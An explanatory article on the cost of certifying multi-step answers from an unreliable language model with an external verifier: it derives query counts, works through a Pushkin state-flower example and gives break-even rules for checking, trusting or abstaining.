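# Generate-then-verify: the cost of certifying multi-step answers suggested by an unreliable model

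## What is generate-then-verify, and why is it needed?

Generate-then-verify is a procedure for answering multi-step questions when the source of the steps is unreliable. A pretrained model, usually a large language model, generates a complete chain of steps from the question to an answer. An external verifier, such as a database, a proof checker or a person, then accepts or rejects individual steps. If the verifier accepts every step, the procedure outputs the chain. If it rejects a step, the procedure discards the chain and takes another one from the model.

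A small example shows what the checking is for. Which flower is the emblem of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the age at which Alexander Pushkin died? The question comes from *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong about how well language models combine facts when they must answer at once, without written reasoning. Suppose a model offers this chain:

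- Pushkin died at the age of 38.
- The 38th state to join the union was Colorado.
- The state flower of Colorado is the columbine.

The statements about Colorado are true, but the one about Pushkin is false. The mistake is easy to make because he was born in 1799 and died in 1837, 38 years later, but he died in February, before his birthday, so he was 37. The 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

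Anyone who believes the chain ends up with the columbine, which is wrong even though two of the three steps are right. Each step starts from the previous one's result, so the true facts about Colorado can't make up for the mistake in the first step. The answer also looks plausible, because the columbine really is a state flower, and a reader who checked only the last two steps would find both correct.

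The faulty chain is an illustration; Google's Gemini 3 Pro, since superseded, got this question right in the LessWrong test. But it got only 34% of the three-step questions right, and every model in the test did little or no better than chance at four steps. Models that can reason at length and search through documents do far better, but they still have trouble with long chains. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave flagship models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Each question needed two to five linked look-ups. When the folder held only the relevant documents, all six models answered every two-step question correctly, but their accuracy on the five-step questions ranged from 55% to 86%. With irrelevant documents mixed in, their five-step accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%. These figures are weak evidence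 of how fast accuracy falls per step, because there were only seven five-step questions and a wrong answer could come from a bad look-up, a bad combination of good look-ups or a mistake by the automatic grader.

### Where the false steps come from

A model's prior is the set of statements it can produce from its training alone. Some of these statements are false, and there are good reasons to expect this to continue. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

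Their explanation is statistical. Pretraining fits a model to the distribution of a large body of text, and some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that would let the model work out one from the others. For these facts, they show that the share a model gets wrong after pretraining should be at least about the share that appears exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training can reduce the errors, but most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who optimise for these tests end up with models that guess.

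The best current models still have gaps in their knowledge and make things up. In a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

### The graph model

In *Prior Knowledge Makes It Possible*, Avrim Blum, Daniel Hsu, Cyrus Rashtchian and Donya Saless turned this situation into a problem about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. They first posted the paper in October 2025 and presented it at AISTATS, a conference on statistics and AI, in May 2026.

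The vertices are entities: people, numbers, places, foods. There are two graphs on these vertices.

- The true graph, *G\**, has an edge between two entities whenever a true fact connects them. It is hidden. Whoever is looking for an answer can learn about it only by asking questions.
- The prior graph, *G*, has an edge wherever the model would suggest a fact. It is in full view, and searching it costs nothing.

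The prior graph may be missing some of the true graph's edges, which are gaps in the model's knowledge, and may contain extra edges, which are false facts.

A question is a pair of vertices, *s* and *t*, and an answer is a path in *G\**, meaning a sequence of vertices from *s* to *t* with a true edge between each vertex and the next. In an example from the paper, the edges "Alice likes pizza" and "pizza is an Italian food" form a path from Alice to Italian food. The Pushkin question differs slightly because it names only *s*, so each suggested chain also supplies *t*. The faulty chain is the path Pushkin – 38 – Colorado – columbine. All three of its edges are in *G*, but the edge between Pushkin and 38 is missing from *G\**, so the path is a candidate but not an answer.

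For most of the paper, Blum and colleagues assume that every edge of the prior is true and study how many look-ups it takes to fill the gaps. False edges become the central difficulty only in a paragraph near the end, which describes generate-then-verify. The procedure is for cases where nobody knows beforehand which part of the prior to trust. It needs a verifier but no special structure in the graph.

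### Asking about a fact and asking for a fact

In this model, a verifier takes a pair of vertices and answers yes if *G\** has an edge between them and no otherwise. Checking one pair is called a verifier query. For example, "Did Pushkin die at 37?" is a verifier query, and the answer is yes.

A retrieval query, by contrast, takes a single vertex and returns one of its true neighbours, picked uniformly at random. A query on Pushkin might return Moscow, where he was born, *Eugene Onegin*, which he wrote, or 37, his age at death. The asker cannot choose which. If *G\** has 200 edges at Pushkin, each query has a 1 in 200 chance of returning his age at death, so getting it takes 200 queries on average (this follows from the definition; the paper does not work through this example). The random choice represents search engines and other retrieval systems, whose users cannot be sure what they will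 get. It understates how well they work, since a real search for "Pushkin age at death" would succeed much more often than 1 time in 200.

A verifier query checks a guess directly, but the person asking must already have one. If the answer is no, that rules out 38 but leaves every other age open. Someone with no idea how old Pushkin was when he died would have to try the ages one by one, and would then face the same problem with the states and the flowers. Even an unreliable prior is therefore valuable, because it narrows a huge number of possible pairs to a few worth asking about. The paper's main theorems establish when a prior is good enough for a handful of retrieval queries to suffice.

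### Why confidence is no substitute

Language models can also state how confident they are in a claim, and asking for that number takes much less work than consulting a verifier, but the confidence comes from the same training as the claim. Whatever put the edge between Pushkin and 38 into the prior may also have made the model confident about it. The verifier's answer depends only on *G\**, because by definition it is yes exactly when the edge is in *G\**.

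*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) gives some evidence of this. Models were generally more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's, and their confidence in correct answers was hard to tell apart from their confidence in incorrect ones. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they came from the user and as high as 60% when they came from the model.

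Models that state similarly high confidence can differ widely in accuracy. Sánchez also ran a quiz on reading charts, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time. Without an outside check of the answers, nobody could have known which model to rely on. The gap between confidence and accuracy can be much larger on harder material. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and Arora (2026) had a frontier model estimate its chance of resolving each of a set of mathematical conjectures. Its average estimate over the 87 problems they kept was 0.617, but it resolved about one in ten.

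Confidence estimates can still be useful. In the same study, they tended to be higher for the problems the model resolved than for those it did not, so they could help in deciding what to try first. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, also found two models that were better calibrated than the human tester, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. But newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Even with perfect calibration, one in twenty of the steps given 95% confidence would be false, and the number would not show which. A yes from a verifier that never makes mistakes, however, establishes that the particular edge is correct. Blum and colleagues assume such a verifier, but databases and human experts can be wrong.

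### The procedure, step by step

Blum and colleagues describe generate-then-verify in a sentence or two. Written out, it looks like this:

1. Take a chain from the prior that has not had its turn yet. If there is none left, stop and report failure.
2. Ask the verifier about the steps of the chain, one at a time and in order.
3. At the first no, drop the chain and go back to 1.
4. If every step has received a yes, output the chain and stop.

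To apply this to the Pushkin question, suppose the prior contains three chains. The first is the chain through Colorado. The second has the right age but confuses Nebraska with Nevada, the 36th state to join the union. The third is correct. A prior that contains both 37 and 38 as Pushkin's age is not unusual, given that one model produced three different birthdays for the same man.

| Candidate | Verifier's answers | Result |
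|---|---|---|
| Pushkin – 38 – Colorado – columbine | no | drop after 1 query |
| Pushkin – 37 – Nevada – sagebrush | yes, no | drop after 2 queries |
| Pushkin – 37 – Nebraska – goldenrod | yes, yes, yes | output after 3 queries |

The procedure outputs the goldenrod after six queries. Asking about every step of every chain would have taken nine, so dropping a chain at its first "no" saved three. The saving depends on where the false steps are. If the mistake had been Colorado's flower instead of Pushkin's age, the verifier would have had to answer three queries before the chain failed. The question about Pushkin and 37 comes up twice, so keeping a list of earlier answers would reduce the total to five.

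With a verifier that never errs, every edge in the output is true, however bad the prior is. But a worse prior increases the number of queries needed, which Blum and colleagues put at roughly *c*/*r^c* for chains of *c* steps that are each true with probability *r*. A bad prior can also make the procedure fail. If the prior had contained only the chains through Colorado and Nevada, the procedure would have run out of candidates after three queries. That failure would have shown only that the prior contained no fully true chain, since the correct path was in *G\**.

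### What the graph leaves out

Blum and colleagues call the graph "a significant simplification" of what a language model knows. Two of its omissions matter a lot for checking.

Every edge is either in *G\** or not, whereas many steps in real reasoning are neither true nor false. Even "Alice likes pizza" is a doubtful case, since liking comes in degrees and changes over time. A mathematical argument may contain the step "let us try induction", and an investigation may begin with "look at the committee minutes first". These steps are choices that can turn out to be useful or useless, and a verifier that judges truth cannot assess them. Sometimes one can replace such a step with a claim, for example that the theorem follows from a particular pair of simpler statements, but somebody has to do that extra work before the checking can start.

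The other, less obvious omission is that an edge records that two entities are connected but not how. Nebraska borders Colorado, so the true graph contains the path Pushkin – 37 – Nebraska – Colorado – columbine. A verifier would accept all four edges, and the procedure would output the wrong flower even though every edge was certified. This problem doesn't arise when all edges stand for the same suitable relation. If each edge means "is equal to", any path of true edges from *s* to *t* proves that *s* equals *t*, and Blum and colleagues mention equivalence as one way to read their edges. When the relations are mixed, someone must also check that the whole chain answers the question, which a verifier that looks at one edge at a time cannot do.

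The same thing happens with much more sophisticated verifiers. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the language. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of the papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper, so the Lean check does not establish the conjecture itself. Finding this out means comparing the formal statement with the one in the paper, which is not always quick. To be sure of the statement in a recent Lean proof of the classification of finite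 simple groups, one would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions.

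## How many verifier queries does it take to certify an answer?

The number of queries depends on how many candidates fail before one passes and how many queries each candidate uses. Blum and colleagues assume that each step the prior suggests is true with probability at least *r*, so a whole chain of *c* steps is true with probability at least *r^c*. From this they estimate an average of about *c*/*r^c* verifier queries. They call this "straightforward to see" and do not write out a proof, but one takes only a few lines.

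Suppose *r* is 0.9 and the question needs five steps. A candidate's first step is true with probability 0.9. If it is true, the second step is also true with probability 0.9, so both are true with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. By the same reasoning, all five steps are true with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Let *N* be the average number of candidates it takes to reach a true one. The search always uses at least one candidate. With probability 1 − *r^c* this candidate is false, and the search then needs another *N* on average. So *N* = 1 + (1 − *r^c*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*r^c*. In the example this is 1/0.59, or about 1.7 candidates, which require about 8.5 queries at five queries each. This derivation assumes that each candidate is an independent draw, which is wrong if candidates repeat one another's mistakes.

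Blum and colleagues write the estimate as O(*c*/*r^c*), meaning that the average number of queries is at most some constant times *c*/*r^c*. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the graph, so for the same *c* and *r* it is the same for a million entities as for a hundred. Size does matter without a prior. They prove that a procedure that starts with an empty prior and outputs only edges it has seen needs on the order of √*n* retrieval queries to connect two of *n* entities, even if every pair of entities has a true edge between them.

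### Stopping at the first failure

The estimate charges every candidate for all *c* steps, but the procedure drops a candidate at its first "no". It always asks about the first step, but it asks about the second only if the first is true (probability *r*), about the third only if the first two are true (probability *r*²), and so on. The average number of queries per candidate is therefore

1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*c* − 1) = (1 − *r^c*) / (1 − *r*).

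For five steps at *r* = 0.9, this comes to 4.1 queries instead of 5. The total, *E*, follows from the same reasoning as the number of candidates. The search pays for one candidate, and with probability 1 − *r^c* it has to start again, so *E* = (1 − *r^c*)/(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r^c*)*E*. Solving for *E* gives

*E* = (1 − *r^c*) / ((1 − *r*) *r^c*).

In the example, *E* is 6.9 queries. For single-step chains, the formula correctly reduces to 1/*r*, the average number of queries needed to find a true fact when each suggestion is true with probability *r*.

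Probability theorists have long known this formula, though it is not in the paper by Blum and colleagues. The search ends once the verifier has answered yes *c* times in a row, because each new candidate restarts the count at zero. This is the same problem as waiting for *c* heads in a row from a coin. Oh, Park and Kim (2022), in *Recurrence algorithms of waiting time for the success run of length k*, trace work on it to the era of Abraham de Moivre, who died in 1754. Mane (2023), in *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k*, gives the same expression for the average wait.

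If each step the prior suggests is true half the time, certifying a five-step chain takes 62 queries on average, just as getting five heads in a row takes an average of 62 tosses of a fair coin. On average, 32 of these queries check the first step of a candidate chain, 16 the second, 8 the third, 4 the fourth and 2 the fifth, so most queries are used to reject chains that fail early.

The table compares the two ways of checking. Its figures follow from the formulas above.

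| Step reliability (*r*) | Chain length (*c*) | Chance that a candidate is true (*r^c*) | Average queries, checking every step (*c*/*r^c*) | Average queries, stopping at the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 59% | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 12% | 164.5 | 72.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3% | 160.0 | 62.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 273.2 | 173.2 |

Stopping early saves little when most candidates are true, because a true chain needs all *c* queries either way. It saves more than half in the two cases where only 12% and 3% of candidates are true. The average number of queries per candidate is always at most 1/(1 − *r*), however long the chains are. At *r* = 0.5, the average is below two. For long chains the total is therefore close to 1/((1 − *r*)*r^c*), without the factor *c*. The estimate of Blum and colleagues is still a correct upper limit, but for a procedure that stops early it is too high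 by a factor of roughly *c*(1 − *r*).

### When the cost becomes exponential

The product *c*(1 − *r*) also determines how fast the cost grows. It is the average number of false steps in a chain of *c* steps if each step is false with probability 1 − *r*. At *r* = 0.99, a 10-step chain contains 0.1 false steps on average, and a 100-step chain contains one.

While this number is well below one, most candidates are true and the search rarely has to start again, so it takes little more than *c* queries. Once the number is above one, a typical candidate contains a mistake. By a standard inequality, which *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) applies to reasoning with a fixed error rate per step, the chance that all *c* steps are true is at most *e*^(−*c*(1 − *r*)), where *e* is about 2.72. The search therefore needs at least *e*^(*c*(1 − *r*)) candidates on average,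 and this minimum is multiplied by *e* each time the chain gets longer by 1/(1 − *r*) steps.

The following figures are for *r* = 0.99, with checking that stops at the first failure.

| Chain length (*c*) | Average false steps, *c*(1 − *r*) | Average queries | Queries per step of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10.6 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 65.3 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 173 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 2 | 646 | 3.2 |
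| 500 | 5 | 15,100 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.3 million | 2,300 |

Increasing the length of an answer from 10 steps to 50 multiplies the number of verifier queries needed to certify it by about 6, while increasing it from 100 steps to 500, also a fivefold increase, multiplies the number by 87.

When steps are fairly reliable, the number of queries per step depends almost entirely on *c*(1 − *r*). Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of chain that can be certified with the same number of queries per step. A chain of 200 steps at *r* = 0.995 takes 1.7 queries per step, the same as a chain of 100 steps at *r* = 0.99. Small mistakes about *r* also matter a lot for long chains. Someone who believes that *r* is 0.99 will expect to certify 100 steps with 173 queries, but if *r* is really 0.98, it will take 327.

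Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested the 1/*r^c* part of the estimate on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each step of the task was to multiply the previous result by one number, add another, and keep the last 16 digits. They first measured the model's error rate, which was 4.9% per step. They then had it work through segments of 1, 4 or 16 steps. A program checked the result at the end of each segment, and if it was wrong, the model redid the whole segment.

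| Steps in a segment | Predicted attempts per segment | Measured attempts per segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.051 | 1.049 |
| 4 | 1.222 | 1.208 |
| 16 | 2.230 | 2.083 |

The prediction was very close for short segments and about 7% too high for the longest. This is good evidence for the formula in the range tested, but even the longest segments averaged only 0.8 false steps, so the test did not reach the lengths at which the number of queries rises sharply.

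The exponential factor also appears when a system votes on answers instead of checking them with a verifier. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) analyses a system that divides a long task into pieces and takes votes on the answer to each piece. If each piece contains *m* steps, the cost of the whole task is proportional to 1/*r^m*, apart from factors that do not depend on *m*. The exponential factor arises in both cases because several unreliable steps must all be right in the same attempt.

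### How many candidates to prepare

Deciding how many candidates to prepare requires more than the average of 1.7. The chance that *m* candidates all fail is (1 − *r^c*)^*m*. At *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 5, this is 41% for one candidate, 17% for two, 7% for three, 1.2% for five, and 0.5% for six, so six candidates are enough for a 99% chance of success.

A 99% chance of success takes 36 candidates at *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 20, 146 at *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 5, and 11 at *r* = 0.99 and *c* = 100. As a rule of thumb, 4.6/*r^c* candidates, rounded up, always suffice, because the chance that *m* candidates all fail, (1 − *r^c*)^*m*, is at most *e*^(−*m r^c*), and *e*^(−4.6) is about 0.01. A 99% chance therefore takes up to about five times as many candidates as the average search uses.

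A budget equal to the average number of candidates is too small. At *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 20, the average search uses 8.2 candidates, but a search limited to eight fails 35% of the time. A generous limit adds few candidates to the average, because most searches stop long before they reach it. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the average number of rounds for a search with a limit. With a verifier that makes no mistakes, a limit of *m* candidates reduces the average from 1/*r^c* to (1 − (1 − *r^c*)^*m*)/*r^c*. For five steps at *r* = 0.9, the averages with a limit of six and with no limit both round to 1.69.

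The number of rejected candidates varies a great deal between searches. *Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (2026) proves the exact distribution of this number for a problem in quantum computing with the same mathematics. The distribution is geometric. In the symbols used here, the probability of exactly *n* rejections before the first success is *r^c*(1 − *r^c*)^*n*. The most likely outcome is no rejections, but long runs of them are not rare.

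The number of queries varies in a similar way. Mane's variance formula gives a standard deviation of 3.2 queries when the average is 6.9 (*r* = 0.9, *c* = 5) and 58 when the average is 62 (*r* = 0.5, *c* = 5). Past failures do not reduce the expected number of remaining queries. If *r* really is 0.5, a search that has just rejected its fiftieth candidate still needs 62 more queries on average.

In practice, nobody knows *r* exactly, and a long run of failures is a reason to doubt the assumed value. At *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 5, six candidates should all fail in only about one of every 200 searches. Such a run suggests that the steps are less reliable than assumed, that the candidates share a mistake, or that there is no true chain to find.

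### The least it can cost

No procedure can certify a chain of *c* steps with fewer than *c* queries. With fewer, at least one step would go unchecked. If that step were false and everything else stayed the same, the procedure would get the same answers from the verifier and output the same chain, which would now be wrong. This holds however good the prior is, as long as the prior could be wrong about any step and each query concerns only one step.

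At *c* = 5, the search needs at least 5 queries, even with a perfect choice of candidates. It takes 6.9 queries at *r* = 0.9, so choosing perfectly would save only 1.9. At *r* = 0.5 it takes 62, so choosing perfectly would save 57.

One can use fewer than *c* new queries by finding a shorter chain, reusing the verifier's answers to earlier questions, or using a verifier that judges several steps at once, but each of these changes the problem. Zhao and colleagues used a verifier of the last kind, a program that combined all the multiplications and additions in a segment into a single multiplication and addition, so that one comparison checked up to 16 steps. Few chains can be shortened like this. For example, no formula combines Pushkin's age at death, the order in which the states joined the union and their official flowers into one simple fact to look up.

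### When there is no true chain

These estimates assume that the prior keeps suggesting chains that have some chance of being true. If *G\** contains no path from *s* to *t*, every candidate is false, so no number of queries will certify one. The search ends only when the prior has no more candidates or the budget runs out, and neither outcome proves that there is no path.

Generate-then-verify can confirm that an answer exists but not that there is none. This is a limitation compared with the procedures that Blum and colleagues study in most of their paper, where successful retrieval includes returning an explicit "NO" whenever *t* cannot be reached from *s*.

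Proving that no path exists requires dividing the entities into two groups, with *s* in one and *t* in the other, and showing that no true edge connects the groups. This takes a "no" for every pair with one entity from each group, because any unchecked pair might be the missing connection. With 1,000 entities, the smallest possible proof takes 999 noes, which show that *s* has no true edges. If each group contains 500 entities, the proof takes 250,000 noes. By comparison, proving that a five-step path exists takes five yeses, regardless of the number of entities.

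Wrong answers from the verifier make the task harder still. In *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold*, Gu, Li and Xu (2025) proved that deciding whether two of *n* vertices are connected takes on the order of *n*² log *n* queries in the worst case, when each query asks whether an edge joins a single pair and each answer has a fixed chance of being wrong. Asking about every pair often enough to be confident of the answer achieves this bound, so no strategy can do better by more than a constant factor. A good prior, which their procedures lack, can avoid most of these queries when a path exists by suggesting where it is, but its suggestions cannot prove that no path exists.

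### The cost of generating candidates

The graph model counts only verifier queries, not searches of the prior. With a language model, however, writing out the chains takes computing time. Since the model completes each chain before the checking starts, it writes *c* steps for each of the 1/*r^c* candidates, or *c*/*r^c* steps in total. This expression overstates the number of queries but is exactly right for the number of steps generated. At *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 20, the model writes 164.5 steps on average and the verifier examines only 72.3 of them. The rest come after a mistake in a chain that the procedure has already dropped, and checking during generation would avoid writing them.

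If generating a step costs *g* and checking one costs *v*, the average total cost is

*g* × *c*/*r^c* + *v* × (1 − *r^c*)/((1 − *r*)*r^c*).

Zhao and colleagues also count the cost of model calls and verifier calls separately. In their formula, the verifier checks the whole chain in one call. If that call costs as much as generating *w* steps, the total cost is (*c* + *w*)/*r^c* times the cost of generating one step.

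Whether generating or checking steps costs more depends on the verifier. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra answer yes or no about a step, the check used 0.874 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as producing a step. At that ratio, generation would account for 72% of the tokens at *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 20, so counting only the queries would leave out most of the total. If a human expert did the checking and each step cost 1,000 times as much to check as to generate, generation would account for about 0.2% of the total cost.

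## When is checking worth more than trusting the prior?

Each step the verifier accepts is one the prior already had right. If every step in the prior were true, as Blum and colleagues mostly assume, checking would be unnecessary, and the only queries needed would be retrieval queries, which return random true neighbours, to fill the prior's gaps. The number of queries depends more on how the prior's facts connect than on how many facts there are.

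### What a prior without false edges can do

The best case is a prior with a large connected piece, or giant component, that is easy to reach from every entity. Blum and colleagues require it to contain at least a fraction γ of each entity's true neighbours. Their procedure sends retrieval queries to both *s* and *t*. Each query has a chance of at least γ of returning an entity in the giant component, so each end needs at most 1/γ queries on average, or 2/γ in total. The rest of the path lies inside the prior, where searching requires no queries and every edge is true by assumption. With γ = 1/2, four queries are enough on average, regardless of the graph's size.

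When the prior is a random graph, a giant component appears suddenly as facts are added. If the *n* entities average fewer than one edge each, the largest connected piece contains only on the order of log *n* of them. At an average of two edges, it contains about 80%. Blum and colleagues prove that a random prior well above the one-edge threshold meets their condition, so a constant number of queries suffices.

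Below the threshold, the prior consists of many small pieces, and a query about *s* usually leads to another small piece that does not contain *t*. The search has to collect entities reachable from *s* and others reachable from *t* until the two collections share a member. As in the birthday paradox, two collections of *q* members each share about *q*²/*n* on average, so an overlap becomes likely only when *q* is near √*n*. With a million entities, each collection needs about 1,000 members; with only 100 in each, the average overlap is 0.01. For sparse true graphs, Blum and colleagues prove a lower bound of about √*n* queries, apart from logarithmic factors, even if one query returns all the true edges that lead out of a piece of the prior. Since a search with no prior also takes about √*n* queries, a badly fragmented prior saves few queries.

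A prior can also contain nearly every fact and still be of little use. Suppose 1,000 entities are split into two equal halves, each with a central entity that has an edge to every other entity in its half. One more edge, the bridge, joins a random outer entity in one half to a random outer entity in the other. The prior contains 998 of the 999 edges, missing only the bridge. If *s* and *t* are in different halves, every path between them crosses the bridge, and the prior gives no clue to where it is. The search has to query one outer entity after another until it reaches an end of the bridge. Even if retrieval never returned a fact that the prior already contained, this would take 250 queries on average, and the number grows in proportion to *n*. Finding the bridge with verifier queries would take far more, because it could join any of 499 × 499 pairs.

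### One trustworthy type of evidence

The procedure for the giant component retrieves the two ends of the path and accepts everything between them without checking, which is risky when some edges are false. In a random graph with a million entities and ten edges per entity, two entities are typically about six steps apart. If each step is true with probability 0.9, all six are true only 53% of the time.

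Blum and colleagues give a way to keep trusting part of such a prior. Suppose its edges divide into *K* types of evidence, such as by kind of source, and each type on its own has a connected piece containing at least a fraction γ of every entity's true neighbours. The procedure then queries *s* and *t* until both are attached to the connected piece of every type, and outputs *K* routes whose middle sections share no edges. If all the facts of one type are true, the route through that type is correct, however many errors the other types contain.

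This robustness requires few queries. After *q* queries at one end, the chance that a particular type is still missing is at most (1 − γ)^*q*, so the chance that at least one type is missing is at most *K*(1 − γ)^*q*. With γ = 1/2, ten queries bring this below 1% for ten types, and fourteen queries do so for a hundred types. In general, the number of queries needed is on the order of (log *K*)/γ, or 1/γ if routes through half the types are enough. The formal proof assumes that the prior has no false edges, but it treats each type separately, so the argument also applies to any type whose facts are all true.

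The procedure returns *K* routes without indicating which is correct, so someone still has to know which type to trust. The condition also fails if every type contains some false facts, which seems likely for a language model because its training mixes sources together. When the condition may fail, Blum and colleagues recommend switching to generate-then-verify.

### The break-even point

They do not say when verification is worth its price, but a rule follows from the formula for the average number of queries. Let *L* be the loss from ending up with a wrong answer instead of a right one, and let *v* be the price of a verifier query, including any delay. Someone who trusts the first chain pays for no queries but gets a wrong answer with probability 1 − *r^c*, so the average loss is *L*(1 − *r^c*). Someone who certifies a chain, with a verifier that makes no mistakes, gets no wrong answers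 but pays *v*(1 − *r^c*)/((1 − *r*)*r^c*) on average. The factor 1 − *r^c* appears on both sides and cancels, so certifying is cheaper when

*L*/*v* > 1 / ((1 − *r*) *r^c*).

For example, if a researcher charges $2 to check a step and *r* is 0.9, certifying a five-step chain costs about $14 on average. Certifying is worthwhile if a wrong answer would cost more than $34. If many people will rely on the same answer, *L* is their combined loss, but the answer only has to be certified once.

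The table gives the break-even point for five-step chains.

| Step reliability (*r*) | Chance that the first chain is wrong | Average queries to certify a chain | Break-even *L*/*v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 62.0 | 64 |
| 5/6 | 60% | 8.9 | 14.9 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.9 | 16.9 |
| 0.99 | 4.9% | 5.2 | 105 |

The break-even point is the average number of queries needed to prevent one wrong answer. At *r* = 0.99, certifying takes few queries but rarely changes anything, because about 95% of first chains are already right. At *r* = 0.5, the first chain is almost certainly wrong, but finding a true one takes 62 queries. The break-even point is lowest between these values, where mistakes are common and a true chain is still easy to find. The average saving is also greatest at intermediate reliability. If a wrong answer is as bad as making 100 queries, certifying saves the equivalent of 35 queries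 at *r* = 0.5, 67 at *r* = 0.68 and 34 at *r* = 0.9, but is slightly worse than trusting the prior at *r* = 0.99.

The break-even point is lowest at *r* = *c*/(*c* + 1), where a chain contains just under one false step on average. For five steps, the minimum is 14.9 queries, at *r* = 5/6, so trusting is better for every *r* if the loss from a wrong answer is smaller than that. For 20 steps, the minimum is 55.7 queries. Near the minimum, the exact reliability matters little. For five-step chains, the break-even point stays below 26 queries for every *r* between 0.7 and 0.95, so knowing only that *r* is in this range is enough to conclude that certifying is better when the loss exceeds 26 queries.

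Longer chains raise the break-even point much more when *r* is low. Going from 5 steps to 20 increases it from 105 to 122 at *r* = 0.99, from 17 to 82 at *r* = 0.9, and from 64 to 2.1 million at *r* = 0.5.

The cost of generating candidates makes trusting more attractive. If generating a step costs *g*, the condition for certifying becomes

*L* > (*gc* + *v*/(1 − *r*)) / *r^c*.

Zhao and colleagues measured an error rate of 4.9% per step for GPT-6 Astra. From this they predicted that 44.8% of unchecked 16-step chains would be right, and 51 out of 100 were. Each of the model's own checks cost 0.874 times as much as generating a step. If these checks were always correct, certifying an answer would be worthwhile when a wrong one costs more than generating 76 steps. Excluding the cost of generation, the threshold would be 40 steps.

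Checking is also expensive for agents that write software. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), checking every step with a small local model raised the total cost to 2.1–2.3 times that of an agent without a verifier. Using the agent's own model as the checker raised it to 3.0–3.9 times. Checks can offset some of this cost by helping the agent finish in fewer steps, but the largest reductions observed were 17% for one model and 19% for another. Checking every step is therefore worthwhile for these agents only if better results justify paying roughly twice as much or more.

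### Whose loss counts

The person who decides whether to check may not be the one who loses most from a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. In the paper's plotted example, the worker loses 14 units by failing instead of succeeding, and the institution loses 26. If the task is a five-step chain with *r* = 0.9 and each query counts as a loss of one unit, the break-even loss from a mistake is 16.9 units. The institution would therefore want the chain certified, but a worker following the same rule would trust it.

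In their model, the benefit of verification is proportional to the AI's error rate, so a better AI makes checking less attractive. The best choice can also change abruptly, as it can under the break-even rule. With a loss of 26 units, that rule favours certifying at *r* = 0.95 and trusting at *r* = 0.951. This small improvement in the prior would increase the share of wrong answers from zero to 22%. The institution would be no worse off on average, because it would save the cost of checking, but the better model would seem worse to anyone who looked only at the error rate.

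### Abstaining

At *r* = 0.5, if the loss from a wrong answer equals that of 30 queries, then under the rule it is better to trust a five-step chain than to certify it, even though the chain is 97% likely to be wrong. That makes sense only for someone who has to give an answer, and often one can say "I don't know" instead. If abstaining carries a loss of *A* relative to giving a right answer, the best choice is whichever of trusting, certifying and abstaining has the smallest loss. The following table shows the losses for five-step chains in units of *v*, with *L* = 30*v* and *A* = 10*v*.

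| Step reliability (*r*) | Trusting | Certifying | Abstaining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.1 | 62.0 | 10 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 | 10 | certify |
| 0.99 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 10 | trust |

The best choice changes at reliabilities of about 0.81 and 0.96. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that a similar pattern is optimal when a system has a fallible check that uses few resources and a reliable one that uses many. If the fallible check's score correctly gives the probability that a response is right, the system should accept high-scoring responses, reject low-scoring ones and use the reliable check only for those in between. The middle range can be empty if the reliable check uses too many resources.

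Without a verifier, one can only trust the model's answer or abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule for this choice in the instructions of tests for language models. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above *t*. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a five-step chain is worth submitting only if its steps are about 98% reliable, or about 99.5% for a 20-step chain.

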